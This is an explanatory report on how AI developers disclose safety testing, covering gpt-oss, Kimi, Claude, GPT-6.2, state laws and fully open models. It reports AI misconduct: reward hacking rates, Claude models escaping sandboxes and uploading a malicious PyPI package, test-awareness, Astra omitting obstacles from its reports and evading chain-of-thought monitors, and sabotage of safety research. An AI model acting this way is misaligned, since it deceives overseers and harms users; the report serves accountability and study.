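The version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* published at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026 describes the set-up in general terms. The researchers trained the biology version with access to a web browser and the cybersecurity version on hacking exercises in a coding environment. They compared both with other open and closed models. The retrained gpt-oss scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already placed below the "High" capability level in its policy. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not add substantially to the danger from existing models, and released it.

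This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, but the comparison with o3 is only partly reassuring. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method and noted that o3 was itself close to the High threshold. o3 had beaten the expert baseline in three of four biology evaluations, all except a test called ProtocolQA. A retrained gpt-oss that did well on ProtocolQA might therefore have changed OpenAI's verdict, and METR made several recommendations about that test.

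OpenAI also served o3 from its own computers, where it could monitor users and cut them off. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because more people can alter it and nobody can supervise them. By that standard, an open-weight model that scores just below o3 could still count as dangerous. Outsiders cannot work out how much margin there was below the High capability level, because OpenAI's published policy describes that level in words and sets no cut-off scores for particular evaluations.

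METR made 17 recommendations in all:

| Subject | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Getting the most out of the retrained model | 7 |
| Additional evaluations and benchmarks | 6 |
| Requests for information | 3 |
| Safeguards | 1 |

OpenAI adopted nine of the recommendations and at least partly addressed the six that METR considered most urgent. An appendix to the model card lists which outside recommendations OpenAI implemented and which it did not. Readers can see where the company and its reviewers disagreed, which a table of final scores would not show.

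Publishing all the code and prompts needed to repeat a harmful retraining experiment would be reckless, because it would help the attackers whom the experiment imitates. Showing the details to outside reviewers and letting them publish their opinion is a reasonable substitute. The value of such a review depends on what the reviewers saw and whether they were free to criticise.

One objection in Transformer's article is that OpenAI decided on the release without external oversight. METR and other reviewers influenced the experiments, but they could only advise, and OpenAI made the decision. The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that OpenAI measured gpt-oss partly against models that were already available, a baseline that rises as more dangerous models are released. If each new open-weight model were 5% more dangerous than the best one before it, each increase would look small,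 but after ten releases the danger would have risen by 63%. Tse and colleagues share this worry and advise developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each release.

According to Transformer, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss but did not publish comparable evaluations. If gpt-oss is the family that met RAND's four criteria, no other developer had fully followed OpenAI's example by April 2026.

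### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of cyberattack material

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the data before training, which Tse and colleagues call one of the most durable defences now available. Safety training makes a model less likely to reveal dangerous material it has learned, but an attacker can undo that training fairly easily. If the model never learned the material, the attacker must teach it. In recent studies, models pretrained on filtered data resisted harmful retraining far better than models given safeguards afterwards, and they performed as well on unrelated tasks.

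The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The Next Web reported, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still above the previous model's 33%.

Moonshot thus disclosed both a decision about data and its measured effect. Most developers that mention filtering describe it only in general terms, so readers cannot tell whether it worked. Removing the data doubled the share of the test's tasks that Kimi K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The effect was still limited, because the model gained 48 points over its predecessor, more than four-fifths of the 57.5 it would have gained without the removal. Much of that gain probably comes from general skill at programming and reasoning, which a developer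 cannot filter out without making the product worse.

Neither score measures what Kimi K3.1 Pro could do after someone trained it on the missing material, which OpenAI tried to measure for gpt-oss. The studies that found filtering durable examined pretraining data, so how far they apply here depends on which training stages Moonshot filtered. Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information, or if the model has a search tool and can look up an attack technique that its training data lacked. Researchers do not yet know which texts produce which abilities, so a developer cannot be sure what to remove.

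Outsiders can check only part of Moonshot's claim. They can download the weights and run hacking tests, and if they know which test Moonshot used and how, they can try to reproduce the 81%. They would need the version trained without the removal to check the 90.5%. They would also need the training data to check the removal itself, because a model may lack a skill even if it was trained on the relevant text.

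Data transparency matters for safety as well as for copyright. Filtering the training data may be the safeguard most likely to survive retraining, but the best evidence for this safeguard is in the data itself, which developers of open-weight models seldom publish.

### Tests that outsiders can run

In reply to the RAND review, defenders of open weights argue that anyone can download the model, so outsiders can run whatever tests the developer left out. Tse and colleagues make this case at length. They argue that independent researchers can compare a developer's claims with the model's behaviour, that many more people can take part than any company could employ, and that testers can use the same tools as real attackers. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) in August makes a similar argument and adds that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Z.AI and Microsoft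 both have a commercial interest in the question, but the argument is sound, though limited.

*The Use of Open Models in Research*, by Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, identifies more than 250 publications whose research required a model's weights, for example to retrain it or examine its internals. It compares these with more than 130 publications on closed models, which researchers can study by sending prompts and examining the answers. The value of open weights to researchers therefore depends on what they are studying.

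| Question | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| How does the released model respond to prompts? | Anyone who can run it can test this | Customers can test this, under the company's rules |
| How dangerous could it become after unrestricted retraining? | Anyone with the skill and computing power can test this | The developer decides who can test this |
| What happens inside it as it answers? | Anyone with the skill and computing power can study this | The developer decides who can study this |
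| What did the developer test before release, and what did it find? | Only the developer can disclose this | Only the developer can disclose this |

Open weights help most with the tests in the second row, which most developers omit. But outsiders can start these tests only after the release. If they discover that a retrained copy is dangerous, the original is already on thousands of computers, and attackers may learn from their paper that retraining is worth the effort. A developer that runs the same test before release can still keep the weights private.

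Cost is another obstacle. Tse and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that only well-resourced attackers can retrain the largest models, but the same expense keeps out most universities and charities. They acknowledge that outside scrutiny depends on people with the skills and coordination to act on what they find. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* is more pessimistic and reports that researchers have built few tools for tampering tests.

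A staged release avoids part of the timing problem. Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access to its GLM-5.3 model, then opened it to more users through its own service, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. The framework presents this as a good example, though Z.AI is one of its two authors and is describing its own product. Outsiders who test during the early stages can still influence the decision to publish the weights, provided the developer chooses them for their competence and is willing to accept unfavourable results.

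### What Gray Swan measured

In December 2026 the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Until then, most public data on model safety had come from developers' own tests, according to the news site iAfrica, which drew on reporting by TechCrunch.

One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. Another measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, and the model obeys them. The table shows the published results, including a figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro from Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

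| Benchmark | Model | Weights | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8% |
| Reward hacking | Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 4.1% |
| Reward hacking | Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.1% |
| Reward hacking | xAI Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% |
| Reward hacking | Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8% |
| Prompt injection | Google Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | 2.3% |
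| Prompt injection | Google Gemini 4 Carbon | Closed | 2.5% |
| Prompt injection | Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 64.7% |
| Prompt injection | Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Open | 94.3% |

Open-weight models were generally much easier to manipulate through prompt injection. A model counts as compromised if at least one of 15 attacks succeeds, so the rates overstate the danger from any single attack. If each attack had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁵. Nemotron's 94.3% would then correspond to about 17% per attack, Kimi's 64.7% to about 7%, and Argon's 2.3% to less than 0.2%. Real attacks are not independent, because attackers learn from failure, but this cannot explain such a large gap between the models.

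Open and closed models divide less clearly on reward hacking. The seven models that cheated least came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and models from Nvidia, Z.AI and Moonshot were among the worst. But two closed models cheated more than half the time, and one of them came from Google, whose newer models did best on prompt injection. The developer's methods and the model's age and size are likelier explanations for these differences than whether the weights are private.

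Part of the gap on prompt injection may also come from filters that companies add to the closed models they host. The unfiltered result is more relevant to someone who plans to run an open-weight model without extra protection. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, was thinking of such users when he said, "you want to know that by default, it has reasonable alignment built in".

Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, which sells hardware and releases its own models. Nvidia's model still had the worst reported result on prompt injection.

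The tracker supports the claim that outsiders can supply missing tests, but only for the first row of the earlier table. These tests do not require open weights, since Gray Swan could run the same benchmarks on closed models. The reported results cover models as their developers supplied them, so they do not show how dangerous Kimi K3.1 Pro or Nemotron would become after harmful retraining. Safeguards against chemical and biological misuse did weaken under sustained pressure in the tracker's tests, which is a reason to test the models after such retraining too.

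Outsiders also cannot tell from Gray Swan's figures what a developer knew. Moonshot may have measured prompt injection before the release, found a rate near 64.7% and decided to go ahead. It may have used an easier test and got a better result, or not tested for it at all. A customer would judge the company quite differently in each case, but cannot tell from the weights which one happened. Nor can outsiders test a version that the developer kept to itself, as the Llama 4 leaderboard episode showed. For gpt-oss, the best public evidence on these questions is METR's review and OpenAI's list of the advice it did not take.

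## Claude: long test reports for a closed model

Outsiders can test Claude only through a service that Anthropic or a partner controls, so much of what they know about Claude's risks comes from Anthropic's own reports. The main report is the system card, which a developer publishes at or near a model's release to describe its capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's cards are long; the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has 319 pages.

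Anthropic released the newest versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is on general sale and blocks many requests in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is more permissive, and organisations must apply to use it.

### Tests of the 5.2 models

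Anthropic tests for ordinary abilities such as programming, for dangerous abilities, and for a tendency to misbehave. It uses the results on dangerous abilities in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets thresholds at which the company must strengthen its precautions. The results below come from Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*; Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026); and *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

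| Subject | Measure | Mythos 5.2 | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Known software flaws found again (CVE Rediscovery) | 89.6% | 78.3% (Mythos 5.1) |
| Cybersecurity | Score on CyScenarioBench | 76.3% | 61.7% (Mythos 5.1) |
| Biology | Working days experts would need to reproduce the teams' results without the model | 15 | 8.4 (Opus 5.5) |
| Protein design | Score for designing new binding proteins in 24 hours | 85.1% | 79.1% (Mythos 5.1) |
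| Containment | Scenarios in which the model used files or credentials outside its sandbox | 3.1% | 21% (Mythos 5.1) |

The number of working days is an estimate by the graders of an exercise in which people worked with Mythos 5.2 on one of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of the 16 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. These are opinions, and a comparison group working without Mythos would have been better evidence. The graders gave none of the reports more than 3 out of 10 for the feasibility of their plans, and the model often overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

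Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its second biology threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what result would have changed the decision. He makes the same complaint about cybersecurity, where Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of the 869 tasks in the ExploitGym test and Anthropic again decided that its higher threshold had not been reached. Without a cut-off fixed in advance, readers can compare scores across models but cannot check the judgement Anthropic bases on them.

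The threshold for AI research is more specific, because it concerns whether AI doubles the company's rate of progress. A few days before the release, METR estimated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.88 (95% confidence interval 1.62 to 2.28). METR also fitted its statistical model 100 times, and 32 of the results were 2 or higher. The estimate was for a newer internal model, not the released one, but Mowshowitz considers the two reasonably close in ability. He argues that Anthropic could not confidently rule out a doubling.

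Anthropic did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have reached this threshold. The day after the release, however, it said in an updated S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, that the company had met the threshold because of the progress it expected from future models. The policy covers acceleration that the company either observes or expects. Customers who read only the system card therefore missed important information that the filing gave investors.

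The containment test used more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. The model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5 had tried to access outside files or credentials in 39% of scenarios, so the rate fell sharply over two versions. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, which had a rate of 3.3%, is about four scenarios and could easily be chance.

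But Help Net Security reports that both 5.2 models flagged possible testing more often than any other recent Claude model. A model may behave better when a situation looks like a test than it would in real use. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes real behaviour harder to predict, and says it also relies on outside testing, monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and studies of the model's internal workings.

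Claude has already behaved worse on the real internet than it had in tests. After a series of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic concluded that Claude had tended to disregard evidence that it was not in a simulation, and had been willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Anthropic considers these cases more serious than the similar behaviour it had described in earlier system cards. The 5.2 card has a section on the model's tendency to publish harmful content to repositories like PyPI, so the incident probably led to a new test.

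### A safety case built from small changes

Anthropic published at least four system cards between June and November 2026, including the June card, one for Opus 5 in July, *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and one for the 5.2 models. With so little time between releases, Anthropic presents its argument about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, as a list of changes to the previous argument.

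Anthropic found that the 5.2 models' ability to act covertly had grown, which weakened some of its earlier claims, but concluded that the remaining evidence was strong enough. Mowshowitz likes the format because it shows readers what is new, but he fears that Anthropic will keep dismissing each small change until the original argument no longer holds. The ratings give some reason for concern, since the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 described Fable 5's alignment risk as "very low", while Anthropic rates that of the 5.2 models as "low".

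### Training data and architecture

Anthropic reports its testing at length but discloses very little about how it made the model. Mowshowitz found no meaningful difference between the training section of the 5.2 card and those of earlier cards. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists Fable 5's number of weights, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. This is consistent with the index, where Claude 4 earned most of the evaluation points but almost none for data or research.

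OpenAI's cards are similar. In the one for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists three sources of training data: public information from the internet, information from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. It says that it filters the data for quality, personal information and harmful content, and that this applies to its other models too. A publisher could not tell from this whether OpenAI had used its articles. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the section on data and training starts on page 6, the next section on page 7, and the assessment of severe risks on page 71.

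This gap affects how much the test results can tell a reader, as the CVE Rediscovery benchmark shows.

### What it would take to repeat CVE Rediscovery

Anthropic gave its models software containing 1,829 CVEs, which are security flaws already listed in a public catalogue, and measured how many they found. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, 11 percentage points more than Mythos 5.1. Random variation on a test of this size is about 1.4 points either way, so the lead reflects a real difference in performance on this test.

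An outsider who wanted to repeat the test would need six things.

| Needed | On the product page? |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Given: Mythos 5.2 at its highest effort setting |
| The list of flaws | Missing |
| The prompts | Missing |
| The tools and time the model had | Missing |
| The number of attempts at each flaw | Missing |
| The rule for counting a flaw as found | Missing |

Anthropic refers readers to the system card for its methods, but these cards have seldom given enough detail to repeat a test. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results in the June card. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or private grading methods. Others needed very large computing budgets, or settings that Anthropic does not offer to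 customers.

The number of attempts alone can greatly change a score. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of finding each flaw on any one attempt. If the tester allows three independent attempts and counts the flaw as found when any of them succeeds, the score rises to 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. A reader who does not know the scoring rule cannot tell that the model is no better.

A high score could also reflect memory, because these flaws were public and descriptions of them or their repairs may have been in the training data. A tester could check this by comparing the model's success on flaws published before and after its training data ends, but would need a dated list of the flaws and a reliable end date for the data. Without these, the tester can't separate the model's skill at finding flaws from its memory of flaws that other people found.

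Finally, a fair repetition of the test requires access to Mythos, which Anthropic must approve. If an ordinary customer ran the test on Fable 5.2 instead, its safeguards would block many cybersecurity requests and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the score would reflect a mixture of the two models.

Some outside evidence supports the general claim that Mythos 5.2 is better at this work. Help Net Security quotes Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, as saying that the model roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in scans of the Firefox browser. The model cannot have memorised flaws that nobody had reported. Mozilla works closely with Anthropic, though, and Grinstead gave no totals. Anthropic also cites a security firm where one in six of Mythos's confirmed finds had been missed by every other leading model the firm tried. Anthropic does not name the firm, so outsiders cannot ask it which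 models those were.

### Comparing one company's model with another's

On the same product page, Anthropic compares Fable 5.2 with rival models on 14 benchmarks and includes a few results in which Fable does not come first. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, leads on a test of business workflows by 53.9% to 51.4%. But Gemini has no score on seven of the 14, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has none on four.

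Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, and an OpenAI cybersecurity model scored 61%. The table lists both scores in the same row, but according to a footnote, the two companies' scores are based on different tasks. The scores therefore don't show which model is better, and the row would be misleading without the footnote.

OpenAI's comparisons need the same care. When it launched GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later, it reported that the model led Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113. The leaderboard had excluded nine tasks in which a fallback model took over from Fable.

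The effect could be large. Suppose all tasks count equally and Fable scored 50%, which would put Astra at 55.5%. If Astra got full marks on the nine extra tasks, its average on the other 113 would be about 52%, a lead of two points. If it scored zero on them, its lead on the shared tasks would be almost ten points. Publishing scores for each task would let readers calculate the actual lead without revealing how either company built its model.

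### Reports from OpenAI, Google and xAI

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, the day the model launched. It covers much the same topics as Anthropic's, with long sections on biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Astra was also the first model OpenAI released that met its "High" threshold for self-improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for admitting this. Each company defines its own thresholds, so the different verdicts on Astra and Mythos do not show that Astra is more dangerous.

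OpenAI also reported unfavourable results. Astra was more likely than its predecessor to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work. It showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that reads its chain of thought. OpenAI also found that the model had become less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), so it adjusted the model's refusals.

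Google and xAI have sometimes published their model cards weeks after launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its card about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a card in August. Until then, customers were using the models without being able to read about their safety tests. Simula also compared Anthropic's June card with cards from OpenAI and Google, and found that Anthropic disclosed more about contamination and about how its models compared with competitors'. However, Anthropic had stopped providing some details about contaminated training data that it used to include.

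Companies also revise their cards after publication. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected several figures that had the wrong model's name on them. It also corrected the effort setting listed for Fable's best result on one test, from "max" to "high". Both errors would have misled anyone trying to repeat the work.

OpenAI made a more substantial change to its GPT-6 Astra card six days after release. According to the card's change log, it clarified which alignment tests it had built after training the model. This matters because a test that guided training can give inflated results. OpenAI also added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable. Such logs are good practice, but a reader who downloads a card on release day may still have a different account of the evidence from someone who reads it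 a week later.

### Reasons to withhold details

Developers have two good reasons to keep parts of a test private. Publishing the prompts that lead a model to a working cyberattack would help attackers. Publishing the questions can also spoil the test, because they can end up in the next model's training data and a rival can train on them deliberately.

These reasons for secrecy apply to some items more than others. The flaws in CVE Rediscovery are already public, so listing them would give attackers little, though it might spoil the test. Publishing the number of attempts, the time limit and the scoring rule carries neither risk, so the value of secrecy cannot explain why these basic facts are so often missing. Developers could publish them for nearly every test, along with a few sample questions, and let a trusted outsider check the rest.

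The case against relying on self-reported results is that the developer decides which tests to run, which version to use, which results to feature and how to describe them. Simula gives an example from the June card. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research by working against attempts to test its own behaviour. The model had also become worse at resisting malicious instructions and at handling users at risk of self-harm. Anthropic reported all this, but, in Simula's view, quietly and under a reassuring headline. Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

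Simula could make this criticism only because Anthropic had published the unfavourable results. That counts in the company's favour, and it suggests that the presentation of results is a bigger problem in these cards than outright concealment. Readers cannot rule out concealment, however, because they cannot tell whether a company ran a test and left it out.

Simula also criticised a safeguard that lowered the model's performance on certain advanced tasks without the user's knowledge. Such a safeguard undermines outside testing, because a researcher who got a poor result would not know whether the model lacked the ability or the safeguard had suppressed it, and might report a dangerous model as harmless.

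### Proposed standards for reporting

Some researchers want a fixed list of what developers must report about a test, so that omissions are easy to see. In 2025 McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It covers what a test measures, how the developer ran it, and how the result influenced its decisions. To meet it, Anthropic would have to explain what its biology exercise contributed to its conclusion about the second threshold, which is close to what Mowshowitz asked for.

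In *EvalCards*, also from 2025, Dhar and colleagues propose a standard disclosure for evaluations in general. They found that other researchers could not reproduce the results in existing reports, readers had trouble finding and understanding the information, and the reports did not meet regulators' needs. A standard form would make it much easier to compare two companies' results on the same benchmark, and to notice when one had used 113 tasks and the other 122.

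Both proposals are voluntary, and they address incomplete descriptions better than selective reporting. A company could fill in every field for the tests it likes and leave out the others. To detect that, outsiders would need a list of planned tests made before the results were known, like the registrations medical researchers file for clinical trials, or their own observer present during the testing.

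### Outside testers and their terms

Three outside organisations tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release: the UK AI Security Institute, METR and a group called Frontier Design. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists outside evaluations by the UK institute and Apollo Research, a safety organisation that studies deception by AI models.

Such a list gives little information about how much each tester could do. For Mythos 5.2, METR studied an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, and thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz infers from the details that METR could run only a few tests of its own.

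Some of the most striking evidence in METR's assessment also came from Anthropic. The company told METR that the model solved a clear majority of an internal set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. It also said that the model nearly reached the top score on a long task, while previous models had completed between half and three quarters of it. METR attributes these results to Anthropic, but readers could easily mistake them for independent findings because they appear in an outside evaluator's report.

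The California policy report by Bommasani and colleagues called on developers to publish the terms of outside testing. Anthropic has disclosed that its initial agreement with METR to investigate the cybersecurity incidents lasts eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary. The promise is welcome, but Anthropic could still end the work by declining an extension.

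METR was at least free to publish a number that was inconvenient for Anthropic, which is better evidence of its independence than a general assurance would be. It published its estimate of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research days before a release in which the company declined to treat the related threshold as met. Mowshowitz based his objection on that estimate.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

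Outside evaluators also depend on employees who can explain how a company trained and tested a model. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI concerned the limits on what employees can discuss with them. The Associated Press reported that on 9 October OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

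The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

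The two accounts could both be partly true. Someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator could still share information that the company had a legitimate reason to protect, and a company could strictly enforce a confidentiality rule because the conversations had become uncomfortable. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised them to share, and neither is public.

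Whoever is right, the episode could make outside evaluation harder. Employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs and are unsure what the rules allow will probably tell evaluators less. Developers could reduce this problem by publishing the terms of each evaluation, including what staff may discuss and who decides in doubtful cases. Readers of the report would then also know what the evaluator could not ask.

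### State laws on frameworks, incidents and audits

Until recently, American developers published safety reports largely by choice. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

The law also requires developers to publish a report on every new frontier model no later than the day of its release. Large developers must include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and state to what extent outside evaluators took part. A delay of several weeks, like those for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, would now break this rule. The law does not require developers to publish prompts, scoring rules or anything else that would let an outsider repeat a test. They may also remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity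 or public safety, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and justify removing it.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These reports are confidential, and the public will get only an annual summary without company names. The law also protects employees whose job is to manage serious risks if they report dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. The list doesn't include private evaluators such as METR, so the protection would not clearly cover conversations like Korbak's.

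New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026 that large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than in California. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that only just exceeds the threshold and far less for the largest companies. The risk of bad publicity is probably a stronger incentive to comply.

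In July 2026, Illinois adopted SB 315, a similar law that goes further and takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. Unlike a reader of the system card, an auditor with access to internal records could find a test that the company ran but left out of the card.

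## Olmo and Apertus: models published with their training data

Two non-commercial projects already publish most of the records that an auditor of a closed model would have to request. Olmo comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit. Apertus comes from a Swiss consortium led by the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. Both models are fully open, meaning anyone can download the training data, training code and evaluation code as well as the weights.

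### What the two projects publish

Ai2 announced Olmo in May 2023 and released the first models in February 2024, according to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on fully open search agents. Olmo 3 followed in November 2025, in versions with 7 and 32 billion weights. In the technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 says it released the whole "model flow", including many checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training) and the data and code for every stage.

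The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* lists the main parts of the Olmo 3 release. The pretraining dataset, Dolma 3, has about six trillion tokens from web pages, scientific papers and code. Dolci contains the post-training data, and OLMES is software for repeating the evaluations. Ai2 also published its training logs, as a member of the Olmo team notes in Interconnects' *Olmo 3*.

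In December 2025 Ai2 released Olmo 3.1, after 21 more days of reinforcement learning on 224 chips, Data Phoenix reports. The newest Olmo language model is Olmo Hybrid, an experimental model from 2026. It has 7 billion weights and was trained on up to six trillion tokens.

The Swiss consortium released the first Apertus models in September 2025, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, after training them on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. Apertus 1.5 came out on 24 July 2026, according to CSCS (2026). For this version, the team continued training the original models and taught them to process images and sound. The model card, Swiss AI's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, lists total training data of 19 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 17 trillion for the larger.

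*Apertus 1.5*, the technical report by Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), links to the training and evaluation code, checkpoints from each main stage, and a list of every training dataset with its version and licence. Apertus therefore discloses the sources, the mixture, the filtering method and the data itself, which are Blankvoort's four grades of data disclosure. A reader can see, for example, that mathematics and code made up about 15% of the text in the first two stages of the new pretraining and 41% in the third.

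Xu and colleagues also explain how they chose their sources. They trained a small model on web text, then repeated the run with a candidate source in place of 30% of the data in the final phase. They included a general source in the mixture only if it improved the test results. They report that copying the smaller model's new image and audio weights into the larger one made training unstable, and that they trained the larger model on only half the planned number of tokens because they wanted the computers for their next project.

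The report also shows how much data some of the team's rules remove. Website owners can use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers to stay away, and the Apertus team applies these requests even to pages collected before the owner objected. For one collection of images and text, excluding sites known to have opted out removed about 2% of the material. The team chose this rule because the alternative, keeping only sites in its database of robots.txt files, would have removed about 96%. Few developers publish enough information for outsiders to dispute a choice like this.

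Apertus has an Apache 2.0 licence, but people who download it must also accept a usage policy and share their contact details. The July model card for Apertus 1.5 promised the technical report and intermediate checkpoints within weeks, and the report came out in October. Until then, users had the weights without the full account of how the team had made and tested them.

### Distance from the frontier

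Mozilla's September 2026 report on open AI gives the best closed model of that spring a score of 60 and the best open one 54, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). The leading open models were Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3. None of the 16 notable releases that Mozilla examined came with the complete data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The six-point gap is therefore between closed and open-weight models, and fully open models are further behind.

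Olmo 3 performs close to open-weight models of its own size. On the 2025 AIME, its 32-billion-weight reasoning model scored 72.5%, against 70.9% for Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size. It scored lower on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions (58.1% against 67.3%), and on a programming test (83.5% against 90.2%). Ai2 trained Olmo on a sixth as many tokens as Qwen. But Qwen 3 32B was several months old when Olmo 3 came out and was not Alibaba's largest model, so scoring close to it does not put Olmo near the frontier.

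Apertus is further behind. Federico Magnolfi, an engineer whose company builds products with it, estimated in Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. The original 70-billion-weight model also scored well below open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning in the Apertus team's own benchmarks. Version 1.5 has narrowed the gap. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models".

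Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Swissinfo that fully open developers have to forgo some data and that this affects performance. These developers also have smaller models and less computing power than the large companies. Because these differences occur together, the comparisons do not show how much of the performance gap is due to openness. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* reports that the next version, due in 2027, will be the largest model the consortium can train on its own infrastructure, which should reduce the difference in model size.

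### Tracing an answer to the training data

Researchers who have a model's training data can search it for the origin of the model's words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds passages in an Olmo answer that appear word for word in the data. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 2 model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, from both pretraining and post-training. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length (458 tokens).

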